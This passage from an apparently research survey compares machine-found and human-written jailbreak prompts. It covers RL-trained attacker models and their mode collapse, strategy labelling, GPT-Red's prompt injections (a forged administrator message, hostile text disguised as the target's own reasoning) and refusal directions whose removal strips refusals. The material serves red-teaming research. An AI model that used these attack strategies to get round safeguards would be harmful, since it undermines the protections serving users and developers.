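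In each round of training, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 requests. A classifier judged the target's replies, and each prompt earned a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training method then compared the 16 prompts for the same request with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \eta}$$

$\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 prompts' rewards, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the text of a prompt more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of the 16 prompts succeed, $A_i$ is about 2.6 for each success and about −0.4 for each failure. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every $A_i$ is zero and that request contributes nothing to the attacker's training.

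A rare success therefore has a large effect. But the formula gives two successful prompts for the same request the same value, even if one repeats an old idea and the other is original.

Tava also trained the target. After every two updates to the attacker, the target was trained to refuse some of the prompts that had just succeeded. It also practiced on harmless requests so that it would not start refusing everything. Each of the three runs had 24 updates to the attacker. Against the original target, the untrained attacker's first prompt worked for at most one of 26 requests kept out of the training. After training, the attacker's first prompt worked for between 58% and 81% of them.

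The strategies also changed. The table shows how successful prompts from the three runs combined divided among seven families early and late in training.

| Family | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing (fiction, stories, thought experiments) | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Format transformation (a summary, list, translation or code) | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Instruction override (ignoring earlier rules) | 16.8% | 7.7% |
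| Contextual manipulation (an innocent backstory) | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Role-play (a persona) | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Obfuscation (encoding, misspelling, splitting) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Authority claims | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| *Successful prompts* | *541* | *5,616* |

The trained attacker began mainly with requests for a different format and ended mainly with fiction and hypotheticals. People use both, but the hand-written prompts that Yu and colleagues collected rely much more on personas, which the attacker hardly ever used.

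The labelling method may explain part of this difference. Tava wrote a short description of each family, and software gave each prompt the label of the most similar description, with no manual check. Each prompt got only one label, so a story with a persona in it could count as hypothetical framing.

The labels also cannot show whether the attacker invented anything. The software had an eighth label, "Other", for prompts that were not similar enough to any of the seven descriptions. None of the successful prompts in the table got that label. This could mean that the attacker used only known strategies, but the similarity threshold may also have been so low that any prompt about a harmful request would meet it. In that case, the software would have labeled an original strategy as whichever human strategy it resembled most.

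### Why a small advantage can be enough

Successful prompts are a biased sample of what the attacker writes. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) counted all prompts from the three runs, including failures. Hypothetical framing made up 6.9%, 6.9% and 8.2% of them in the first three updates and 74.3%, 62.0% and 41.1% in the last three. The attacker was writing more of these prompts, so the shift in the earlier table is not only due to which prompts succeeded.

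A strategy does not need a large advantage to spread this far. Suppose that 7% of an attacker's prompts use fiction, and that these succeed 1.6 times as often as the rest. In the next round, each strategy's share is proportional to its number of successes. If $s_n$ is the share of fiction after $n$ rounds, then

$$\frac{s_n}{1-s_n} = 1.6^{\,n}\,\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

Fiction's share rises from 7% to 11%, 16%, 24%, 33% and then 44% after five rounds, and reaches 89% after ten. With an advantage of 1.3 instead of 1.6, it is only 22% after five rounds. The other strategies may still work well in this example, but their share falls because they succeed less often than fiction.

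This is only an illustration. Real training adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens instead of copying successful prompts, and the target was changing at the same time. Tava reports advantages of 1.55 to 1.80, but they compare prompts that closely resembled a success from the previous round with all other prompts for the same request, regardless of strategy.

In the first three updates, hypothetical framing made up 18.4%, 14.5% and 10.5% of the successes in the three runs. By a rough estimate from its share of all prompts, it succeeded 3.0, 2.3 and 1.3 times as often as the other families. The larger this early advantage was in a run, the larger hypothetical framing's final share.

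However, three runs are too few to establish a pattern, and a more detailed test gave little support to the idea that success drives the changes. If it does, a family over-represented among the successes in one round should grow in the next. Within the three runs, the correlations between over-representation and growth were only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The correlations were higher in the follow-up experiment, from 0.30 to 0.65, but it had only one run per condition.

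Nobody knows why hypothetical framing had an advantage. It may exploit a weakness in Phi-4-mini, or the judge may have scored it too highly, since narrative answers are hard to judge. If the judge misclassified harmless stories as harmful answers, the attacker would have learned to ask for stories whether or not they contained anything useful. Tava did not check the verdicts against human ratings or a second judge, and lists bias in the judge as one possible source of the advantage.

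### Mode collapse

*Mode collapse* happens when a trained attacker comes to use only one or a few kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported it earlier in 2026, and Tava set out to reproduce it with a fixed measure.

A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar content have similar numbers. The distance between two embeddings measures how different the prompts are. Tava averaged the distances between prompts for the same request and divided the result by the corresponding average for the untrained attacker. The three runs ended between 0.60 and 0.64, which means that the attackers lost 36% to 40% of their original variety by this measure.

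The follow-up tested possible causes with three new runs from the same starting point.

| What changed during training | Variety after 12 updates | Variety after 24 updates | Hypothetical framing near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and target | 0.89 | 0.55 | 57–62% of prompts |
| Attacker only | 0.50 | 0.52 | Alternated in first place with format transformation |
| Attacker and target, with the attacker learning at half speed | 1.00 | 0.71 | 32–38% of prompts |

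Variety fell sooner when the target stayed the same than when it kept learning, which suggests that the narrowing did not happen because the target learned to block all but a few strategies. Training the target seems to have delayed the loss of variety by about six updates without preventing it. Making the attacker learn more slowly delayed the loss further, but also made the attacker less successful.

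Tava concludes that the narrowing probably begins with the reward. Already in the first update, successful prompts for a request resembled each other more than the attacker's prompts did in general. Training on success therefore made the attacker's prompts less varied, and nothing in the reward counteracted this. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test a reward that includes credit for variety.

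The attacker's prompts can also become less varied in ways that a list of strategies does not capture. In one of the older runs, the mix of families became more even while the prompts within each family became more alike. In the new run where both models learned, 83% to 88% of the attacker's prompts eventually began with the same four words. In the last six updates, prompts with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had largely given up approaches that still worked about half the time.

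This matters for comparisons with human prompts, because fiction could make up three quarters of a trained attacker's output without being three times as effective as everything else, and the rarer strategies may still work. The leading strategy also varied between runs. By the end of one of the original runs, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes, while in another it accounted for 32%, almost tied with innocent backstories at 30%. Researchers who saw only one of these runs would have drawn different conclusions about what machines find, depending on which one they saw.

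Each new condition had only one run, so chance may explain some of the differences between them. Two runs with identical settings until the target's first update already differed by 0.16 in variety score at that point. All the embeddings came from one model. Longer prompts also tend to score as more alike, and the attacker's prompts grew longer during training, which accounts for part of the measured loss of variety. The experiments used one small attacker and one small target, with single prompts instead of conversations. This kind of training can produce mode collapse, but these experiments can't show how far it would go in much larger models.

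### GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5, one of the company's most capable models at the time. For each task, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting an assistant to leak private data. It usually also receives the user's latest message and the text it may alter. It can test drafts on the target and use the results to revise them before submitting a final version. The training rewards it only if the attack succeeds and follows the rules about what a real attacker could change.

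GPT-Red learned by *self-play*, in which the attacker and its targets train against each other. At first it wrote blunt orders to ignore previous instructions, a strategy people have used since the first jailbreak prompts. As the targets learned to resist these, more elaborate attacks appeared. The most unusual one presents hostile text as the target's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues describe this attack as new when GPT-Red found it, although another group discovered it at about the same time.

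Other successful attacks were much more familiar. In one test, GPT-Red attacked an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, trying to change a price. It succeeded with a message that it falsely attributed to a trusted administrator. Human attackers also often fake the source of their text.

Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest. With a single attempt and no chance to test it, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants. It did better when it could test its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept making progress. Instructions alone are evidently enough to make a capable model a competent attacker, and GPT-Red's training helps mainly with difficult targets.

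Mode collapse was a problem at this scale too. In preliminary runs against a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Collapse was more likely when only the attacker trained, and those attackers did worse against targets they had not trained on. This fits Tava's finding that variety fell sooner against an unchanging target.

Wallace and colleagues' solution was to train against many targets that resist different kinds of attack, so that no single attack works on all of them. To test this, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models and then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which the researchers take as evidence that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

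The result is weaker evidence of variety than it may seem, because an attack can fail on another model due to its wording even if the strategy would work there in a different form. In Ji and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing alone greatly reduced the success of readable prompts. The GPT-Red researchers also say that its attacks vary widely within the same task, but they base this on reading examples. Using a measure like Tava's to compare attackers trained against one target with attackers trained against many would be more convincing.

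Most of the reported results concern prompt injection, so they are weak evidence of which strategies GPT-Red would use to get forbidden information. People also use role-play much less in injections than in jailbreaks, so the lack of personas among GPT-Red's best-known attacks isn't evidence that personas have stopped working as jailbreaks.

GPT-Red's training included some jailbreak tasks, in which the attacker tried to steer a conversation towards a harmful request over one or several turns. The reward rose as the target's answer came closer to the most harmful answer possible, so an attack that only avoided a refusal received little reward. Wallace and colleagues also rejected attacks that did not resemble plausible user conversations, and attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for it in another form, such as a translation.

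These rules make the training more realistic, but they also restrict what the attacker can find. Gibberish suffixes would fail the plausibility test, and so might a long DAN-style prompt. An attacker trained under these rules would therefore produce prompts that resemble human conversation, whether or not such prompts are the most effective.

The findings about training probably apply to jailbreaks better than the findings about strategies do. The tendency to collapse comes from rewarding success without rewarding variety, and appeared in both Tava's small jailbreak experiments and OpenAI's work on injections. Training against several targets may well help with jailbreaks too, but Wallace and colleagues do not report testing this separately.

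## How much of the resemblance is independent discovery?

Automated attacks have probably found some human strategies independently, but fewer than the reports of rediscovery suggest. Most automated methods use human jailbreak prompts or strategies at some stage, and the few that use none produce text that is hard to classify. The evidence for independent discovery is strongest for unusual formats and fictional settings, and weakest for role-play. People use role-play more than any other strategy, but it is most prominent in machine attacks when the attacker's instructions recommend it.

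### Where the human material comes in

Some searches begin with human jailbreak prompts. Nurlanov and colleagues describe the genetic AutoDAN, which shares only its name with Zhu and colleagues' method, as an evolutionary algorithm that starts from a curated set of human-written prompts, then repeatedly makes variants and keeps the best. If a final prompt assigns a persona, the persona was probably in the starting set. A related method, Prompt-based Random Search, searches for a suffix but puts it inside a long template that people wrote for the particular model.

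An automated search can succeed without starting from human prompts. In Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison, the genetic AutoDAN, which starts from human prompts, succeeded on 90.2% of requests with Vicuna but only 2.4% with Llama 2. RAILS, which uses no human prompts, reached 90.2% with Llama 2. These success rates don't show whether RAILS finds the same strategies as people.

Other researchers put human knowledge into the attacker's instructions. Rainbow Teaming uses a preset list of strategies, and *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) supplies a list of techniques and some human-written examples.

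Human prompts can also influence an automated attacker through its training. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) selected 2,000 varied jailbreak prompts from WildTeaming, which mined users' conversations for tactics. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write imitations of these prompts for new requests, each with the reasoning leading up to it. They trained the attacker on these imitations before it started learning from its own successes.

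An attacker model with none of this help may still have been pretrained on jailbreak prompts. People began posting them in large numbers in December 2022, and most attacker models in recent studies are newer than that. Their training text therefore probably included some, though this is unconfirmed.

The table ranks the methods by how much they take from people, starting with the most.

| What the method takes from people | Examples | What a familiar strategy in its output could mean |
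|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts as starting text | Genetic AutoDAN | The strategy survived the search |
| Strategies or examples in the instructions | Rainbow Teaming, AutoAdv | The attacker followed its instructions |
| Jailbreak prompts in special training | Jailbreak-R1 | The attacker learned the strategy from the examples |
| General pretraining, which may include jailbreak prompts | AutoDAN-Turbo, Tava's attacker, GPT-Red | Discovery or memory |
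| A readability term learned from human text | Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN | Discovery, or a bias towards ordinary phrasing |
| Only a wanted opening for the reply | GCG, RAILS | Discovery, if the label is right |

Even the last row draws on human ideas, because the target opening came from hand-written prompts. A suffix containing "Sure" is therefore a poor example of independent discovery.

### What happens without human examples

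The AutoAdv experiments suggest that an automated attacker gains quite a lot from seeing human strategies, which it should not if they were easy to find. The attacker, Grok 3 Mini, prompts its target over several turns and revises its approach after each refusal. It had limited success when it wrote prompts from scratch, so Reddy and colleagues gave it five or six successful prompts written by people, some with notes on why they worked. They also required it to use at least one technique from a list that included fictional framing, research pretexts, disguised wording and prescribed formats.

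Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025), in *AutoAdv*, a second paper with the same title, measured the contribution of each part of the system. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the attacker had up to six turns for each of 100 requests. The success rates were:

- complete system: 95%
- without the record of past successes: 89%
- without automatic changes to the attacker's randomness: 88%
- without the listed strategies: 86%
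- without the human examples: 78%

The examples made the largest difference. The listed strategies had about as much effect as the randomness setting, which contains no knowledge of jailbreaks. With 100 requests, a rate of 86% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the gap between 86% and 88% could easily be due to chance.

These results suggest that rediscovery isn't easy, but they don't settle the question. Each test removed only one of the two kinds of help, so no test measured an attacker that had neither. The examples also show the attacker how long and detailed a prompt should be, so without them it may have thought of the same strategies but written worse prompts.

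Guo and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training a second attacker, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, from the same base model but without the imitation stage. Across eight targets, it succeeded about 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the full version. Its attacks were also less varied, with an average diversity score of 0.86 against 0.98. It still did slightly better than AutoDAN-Turbo, which had a 52% success rate in the same tests. The human prompts clearly improved the attacker's results, but it could still succeed without them.

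The diversity score measures how similar prompts are, so it can't be used to tell which strategies disappeared. Two of R1-Zero's prompts in the paper's appendix look like hand-written jailbreaks. One presents a harmful request as a question about good security practice, and the other sets up an imaginary investigation with whistleblowers. Neither gives the target a character to play, whereas a sample from the fully trained version tells the target to write as a friend who uses slang. A few chosen examples can't establish a difference, but labelling all the output from both attackers by strategy would show whether the personas came from the human prompts.

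The benefit of human strategies also depends on the attacker model. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) added descriptions of human strategies to TAP, which searches through a tree of prompts, and tested it against GPT-OSS 120B. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, TAP succeeded on 57.7% of requests without the descriptions, and adding them raised this by 34.7 percentage points. With the much smaller Granite 3.3 8B, it succeeded on 88.7% without them, and adding them raised this by only 7.3 points. One attacker's poor results without human strategies are therefore weak evidence that machines in general can't find them.

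### How labels and instructions can create a match

The model that Morasso and colleagues used to sort prompts by strategy also mislabelled some of them as role-play. Their main method gives the attacker an identity, such as a student or a transport manager, and has it write in that person's voice. The target doesn't have to play anyone, so this isn't role-play in the usual sense. But many of the prompts began by mentioning the user's job and hobby, which led the model to label them as role-play. The researchers estimated that this affected 20–25% of prompts.

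After checking prompts by hand, the researchers told the labelling model to use "roleplay" only when a prompt explicitly asks the target to take on a role. They say this made the labels more accurate. The change also raised the measured share of role-play for ordinary TAP, their baseline. This increase is odd, because a narrower definition should normally lower a count or leave it unchanged, and they do not explain it. Their finding that TAP relies heavily on role-play while their own method uses a more even mix of strategies therefore depends partly on how they worded the definition.

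The definitions also overlap. The labelling model's examples of role-play include a word game in which harmless words stand for forbidden ones, which most human lists would class as obfuscation. DAN, the best-known persona prompt, is given as an example of a different strategy, "virtualization". Morasso and colleagues checked the automated verdicts on attack success against a person's, but give no comparable figure for the strategy labels.

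A small calculation shows how much such errors can matter. Suppose that 30 of an attacker's 200 prompts use role-play, and that a labeller finds all 30 but wrongly marks 20% of the other 170, or 34 prompts. It reports 64 role-play prompts, which is 32% instead of 15%, and more than half of them are mistakes. In general, if the true share is $p$, the labeller finds a fraction $s$ of the real cases and it wrongly marks a fraction $f$ of the rest, the reported share is

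$$r = sp + f(1-p).$$

With these error rates, the labeller would label 20% of prompts as role-play even if none were. Researchers can estimate $s$ and $f$ from a hand-checked sample, then calculate the true share as $p = (r-f)/(s-f)$, which here gives $(0.32-0.20)/(1-0.20) = 0.15$.

The correction works only if the error rates come from the same kind of prompt. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks 2% of the human prompts without role-play as role-play, because people seldom begin by stating their job and hobby. If 15% of the human prompts do use role-play, its count would be 16.7%. Machines would then appear to use role-play nearly twice as often as people, although the true shares are identical.

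AutoAdv labels its successful prompts by keyword. Words such as "study" and "analysis" mark a prompt as a research context, while "imagine" and "what if" mark it as a hypothetical scenario. A prompt that asks for its answer as a case study could therefore count as a research context. The later version uses 28 preset categories and gives the attacker the five highest-ranked techniques as hints, so a labeling error can influence the next prompts.

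Even a correctly labelled strategy is not evidence of independent discovery if it came from the attacker's instructions. The instructions that Morasso and colleagues adapted from TAP recommend disguising sensitive words, using role-play and then trying something creative, so TAP's heavy use of role-play is unsurprising. Tava's attacker, which received no such advice, used a persona in fewer than 4% of its successful prompts. The two studies had different targets and labelling methods, but the contrast suggests that instructions account for much of the role-play in TAP's output.

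Instructions can suggest a strategy by accident. The original TAP instructions give the attacker an opening to aim for in the target's reply. In early runs, two attacker models, Kimi K2.5 and a version of Qwen3, often demanded this opening in their prompts. A reader who saw only the prompts might have concluded that the models had rediscovered prefix injection. When Morasso and colleagues removed the opening from the instructions, success rates rose by up to 17.5 percentage points.

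### The case for convergence

The best argument for independent discovery is that very different searches produce similar strategies. RAILS swaps random tokens and never consults an attacker model. Tava's attacker writes fluent prose and learns only from whether it succeeds. The novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment saw a plain request fail and made up an excuse. All three searches produced fictional settings, prescribed formats or innocent pretexts.

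These searches all attack the same kind of model. A model trained on human writing has learned that a story, a table and a safety manual each call for different text, so an attacker can try to get a different answer by making the request call for a different kind of document. On this view, people and machines can find the same strategies without copying each other because they are searching for weaknesses in similar targets.

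The mix of strategies also differs from what simple copying would produce. Nearly half of the prompts in Yu and colleagues' collection ask the model to simulate another AI system, as DAN does. An attacker that copied prompts from the internet should produce many like these, but Tava's attacker wrote mostly requests for other formats at first and mostly fiction later.

Developers have trained their models against DAN, which weakens this argument. When human-written jailbreak prompts succeed less often than plain requests, as they did on GPT-4 Turbo in the AutoDAN-Turbo tests, an attacker model that learned them in training will soon learn to stop using them. The lack of personas in its output may therefore reflect the target's defences rather than the attacker's training data. An attacker could also learn from published prompts that fiction works, but use it more or less often than people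 do.

The changes during training are harder to explain by memory alone. In Tava's experiments, pretraining can account for the hypothetical prompts the attacker wrote at the start, but not for how common they became. The attacker learned, without being told, that fiction earned more reward than most of the alternatives, though it may not have invented fiction as a strategy.

Other results also suggest that training selects strategies more than it creates them. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B a more effective attacker, but that the successful attacks of the best trained versions were, on average, slightly less diverse than those of the original model. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both success and diversity, but it also made some training runs collapse.

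### The case for inheritance and broad categories

The opposing argument is that everything a language model learns about persuasion comes from human writing. Removing jailbreak prompts from its training text would still leave novels, thought experiments, confidence tricks, and advice on getting past an unhelpful official. A model trained on these doesn't need to discover that an innocent reason makes a request more acceptable. In the AutoAdv and Jailbreak-R1 experiments, attackers did better when they were also shown human jailbreak prompts, so general knowledge of human writing evidently doesn't supply everything they can use.

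The same argument applies more weakly to AutoDAN's suffixes, because its readability term favours common human phrasing. RAILS is the main exception, and its output is also the hardest to label.

Broad categories make the problem worse. A prompt that describes the form of the answer counts as a format strategy, one that gives a reason counts as a pretext, and one with an invented setting counts as fiction. Nearly all readable prompts, except very short ones, fit at least one of these categories. Damianakis and Psounis's six classes were broad enough to cover every relevant category in the earlier lists. Even the fake reasoning that Wallace and colleagues present as a novel attack from GPT-Red would fit, since it misrepresents where text comes from. Finding that machines use "human strategies" means very little if the scheme is broad enough to include an attack described as new.

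Supporters of convergence can answer that a broad category is still informative if it appears more or less often in an attacker's prompts than in ordinary ones. People often ask chatbots for stories and tables, so finding a few among an attacker's prompts doesn't show convergence. But if the share of fiction in an attacker's prompts started at the level found in ordinary prompts and rose tenfold, the breadth of the category wouldn't explain the increase.

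A search guided by success can also settle on text that matches none of the known hand-written strategies. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) trained a prompt generator to make GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce toxic or untrue text. Without a reward for variety, the generator produced a very narrow range of prompts, and with GPT-2 these were little more than repetitions of "would you". The experiment wasn't about getting past refusals, so it is only loosely comparable to jailbreaking.

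The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. Attackers that write prose mostly inherit their ideas, and the target and the judge determine which ones spread. Token-level searches inherit less, but there is still little evidence that they find more than formats and agreeable openings.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A better test would compare two attackers that differ only in their exposure to published jailbreak prompts. Researchers would train both on text from before such prompts were public, and give one of them a collection of the prompts as well. They would have to search the older text for stray examples, since dates on web pages are unreliable. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* used one language model to attack another in February 2022, ten months before the DAN prompt spread. The test would be expensive, because researchers would have to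 pretrain an attacker good enough to challenge current models using only the older text.

Both attackers would receive only the harmful request, with no suggested techniques or desired opening for the reply. Each attacker would then train several times against the same targets, because the leading strategy varied between Tava's runs. Some targets should have had no training against known jailbreak prompts. Otherwise, both attackers might avoid personas only because developers had already blocked them.

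People would then label the prompts without knowing where they came from. The set would mix prompts from both attackers, before and after training, with human jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts of similar length. A harmful request would reveal that a prompt was an attack, so the researchers would replace every request with the same placeholder. This would also prevent a prompt from getting the "code" label just because its request was about programming, a problem Ji and colleagues noticed in their own counts. The labellers would use definitions fixed in advance and could choose as many labels as they needed or "none of these". The researchers would report how well the labellers agreed for each strategy.

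The results for personas, for example, could then point to different explanations:

| Use of personas after training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both attackers use them much more than ordinary prompts do | The strategy can be found without reading jailbreak prompts |
| Only the attacker that read jailbreak prompts does | It inherited the strategy |
| Neither uses them more than ordinary prompts do | Any match comes from the breadth of the category |

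Jailbreak-R1 and R1-Zero come fairly close to the first part of this design, since they share a base model and only Jailbreak-R1 was trained on imitations of jailbreak prompts. But the base model dates from 2024 and may already have been trained on such prompts, and Guo and colleagues measured variety without labelling strategies. Blind labelling of both attackers' existing output would need far fewer resources than training new models. It could show which strategies the imitation stage added, but not where R1-Zero's strategies came from.

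Even the full test would not rule out the influence of older human writing. Text from before 2022 is full of characters, stories and false claims of authority, so an attacker trained on it might use a persona because its training data included so much fiction. The test could show that machines can reach the same strategies without training on jailbreak prompts. To find out whether they need human writing at all, researchers would need searches like RAILS, with labels checked against random strings.

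## Do hand-written and machine-found prompts act on the model in the same way?

Hand-written and machine-found prompts seem to share part of their effect. In the open models researchers have examined, a persona prompt and a string of gibberish can both weaken the internal activity that leads to a refusal, and a change that blocks one often blocks the other. But successful prompts differ in how much they weaken this activity and in what else they do to the model. Most of the evidence on machine-found prompts comes from GCG's suffixes, which look nothing like hand-written prompts, so it is of little use for understanding the readable prompts in which automated search appears to have rediscovered a human strategy.

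### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activation*. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers that each compute 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers often read the activation at the end of the prompt, because it can reflect everything before it and because the model is about to start its reply.

We can treat such a list as the coordinates of a point. If harmful requests tend to lie in one region and harmless ones in another, the line from one region to the other gives a *direction* in activation space. The usual way to find it is to subtract one average from the other:

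$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} a(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} a(x)$$

Here $H$ is a set of harmful requests, $B$ is a set of harmless ones, and $a(x)$ is the activation for request $x$ at a chosen layer and token.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 4) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then $r$ is (4, 3), with length 5. A point's position along this direction is four times its first number plus three times its second, all divided by 5. The table adds two invented jailbreak prompts that contain the average harmful request.

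| Prompt | Activation | Position along $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| Harmless request | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmful request with a persona | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| Harmful request with a gibberish suffix | (5, −3) | 2.2 |

The two jailbreak prompts are 5 units apart, as far as the average harmful request is from the average harmless one, even though both end up almost as low along $r$ as the harmless request. Measuring only the position along $r$ would make their effects look the same.

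Researchers contrast different sets of prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares requests that a model refused with requests it did not, and reads the activation at the last token in one model and five tokens from the end in another. Two papers can therefore both report a "refusal direction" but measure slightly different things.

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something from activations, such as whether a prompt is harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use *steering*, in which they add a vector to the activations, or subtract one, while the model is running and see whether its reply changes.

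### The case for a shared mechanism

The best-known result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which used the difference of means to find a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Cancelling activity along this direction largely removed the models' ability to refuse harmful requests, and adding to it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

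If refusal depends so heavily on one direction, any successful jailbreak prompt might have to reduce activity along it, whether a person or an automated search wrote the prompt. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and they describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the direction.

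Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared hand-written and machine-found prompts directly in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They collected 25 types of jailbreak, mostly from Wei and colleagues, and combined them with 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they calculated a *jailbreak vector*, the average change in activation when the jailbreak is added to a request. They then subtracted each vector while the model processed 20 previously successful jailbreak prompts of each type. The table shows the percentage that still succeeded, averaged over all types.

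| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIM persona | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Prefix injection | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal suppression | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Request for a Wikipedia article, with a title | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Random vector of the same size | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% |

On Qwen1.5 14B, the vector from AIM, the Machiavelli persona, stopped all 240 test prompts, including the 20 with GCG suffixes. The GCG vector also stopped all 240, including the 20 that used AIM, even though the two kinds of prompt have almost nothing in common as text. Adding either vector to plain harmful requests also caused jailbreaks. Across the three models, the GCG vector got answers to 79% to 93% of the requests and the AIM vector to 50% to 87%, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

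The random vectors are an important control because any disturbance to a model's activations can make a jailbreak fail. On Qwen1.5 14B, a random vector cut AIM's success rate to 30%, largely because the replies broke off after a few words. Subtracting a jailbreak vector usually produced a clear refusal instead.

This is good evidence that the prompts share something, but the shared part may be small. In the invented example above, the persona changes the activation by (−3, −3) and the suffix changes it by (0, −7). If we subtract the suffix's change from the persona prompt, we get (2, 8), whose position along $r$ is 6.4. That is the same position as a plain harmful request, so the model would presumably refuse, even though the two prompts changed the activation in different directions. This kind of transfer requires only that both changes reduce activity along the refusal direction.

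The angles between the real vectors also suggest a partial overlap. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.71 in the invented example. Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share "a common component", but do not claim that they work identically.

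Subtracting a vector might also stop jailbreaks by making the model refuse more requests in general, including harmless ones. The transfer tests used only harmful requests, so they can't rule this out. When Chowdhury and colleagues cancelled the effect of a role-play scenario, refusals of matched harmless requests rose too. Repeating Ball and colleagues' test with harmless questions inside the same jailbreak prompts would show how much of the transfer comes from a general increase in refusals.

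### Transfer between models

Jailbreak prompts that work on one model often work on another, which could also point to shared causes. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this transfer in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each prompt from each model.

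The study measured how similar two models were using 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, it found the 100 others whose activations were closest in each model, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

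Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training three models to imitate other models' answers to harmless questions. For one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Known jailbreak prompts that were strong on the imitator then became more successful on the model it had imitated, as did new suffixes that GCG found on the imitator. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit how models represent text in general, not only the gaps in safety training that mismatched generalization describes.

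The experiment included both familiar strategies and GCG suffixes, and making the models more alike helped both to transfer. This suggests that both depend on something in the models' general representations, though not necessarily the same thing. Similar models may share several weaknesses, and each kind of prompt could exploit a different one.

### The case for several mechanisms

If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, a probe trained on some of them should also predict whether others succeed. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the activation at the end of each prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

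The probes' accuracy on attack methods seen in training was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then repeatedly trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy on the unseen attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes for the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training, did consistently better. Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

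This result and Ball and colleagues' could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the two experiments measured different things. A jailbreak vector captures what changes when someone adds a jailbreak to a request. The probes had to distinguish prompts whose jailbreak succeeded from prompts whose jailbreak failed. If all attacks reduce activity along the refusal direction but succeed or fail for other reasons, such as whether the model can follow the instructions, the vectors would transfer even though the probes would not.

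The probes may also have had too few successful examples to learn from. On Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful attack worked on only 14% of requests, or about 42 out of 300. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect. Another of their results gives some support to the idea of a common element. When they used probes trained on jailbreak prompts to steer models that were answering plain requests, they could make the models more or less likely to comply, so the probes had evidently learned something about compliance as well as about particular attacks.

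Another limitation is that the design tests whether one attack resembles the other nine, not whether hand-written prompts differ from machine-found ones. A low score therefore can't show a difference between the two groups, because two hand-written prompts might differ from each other just as much.

### More than one direction for refusal

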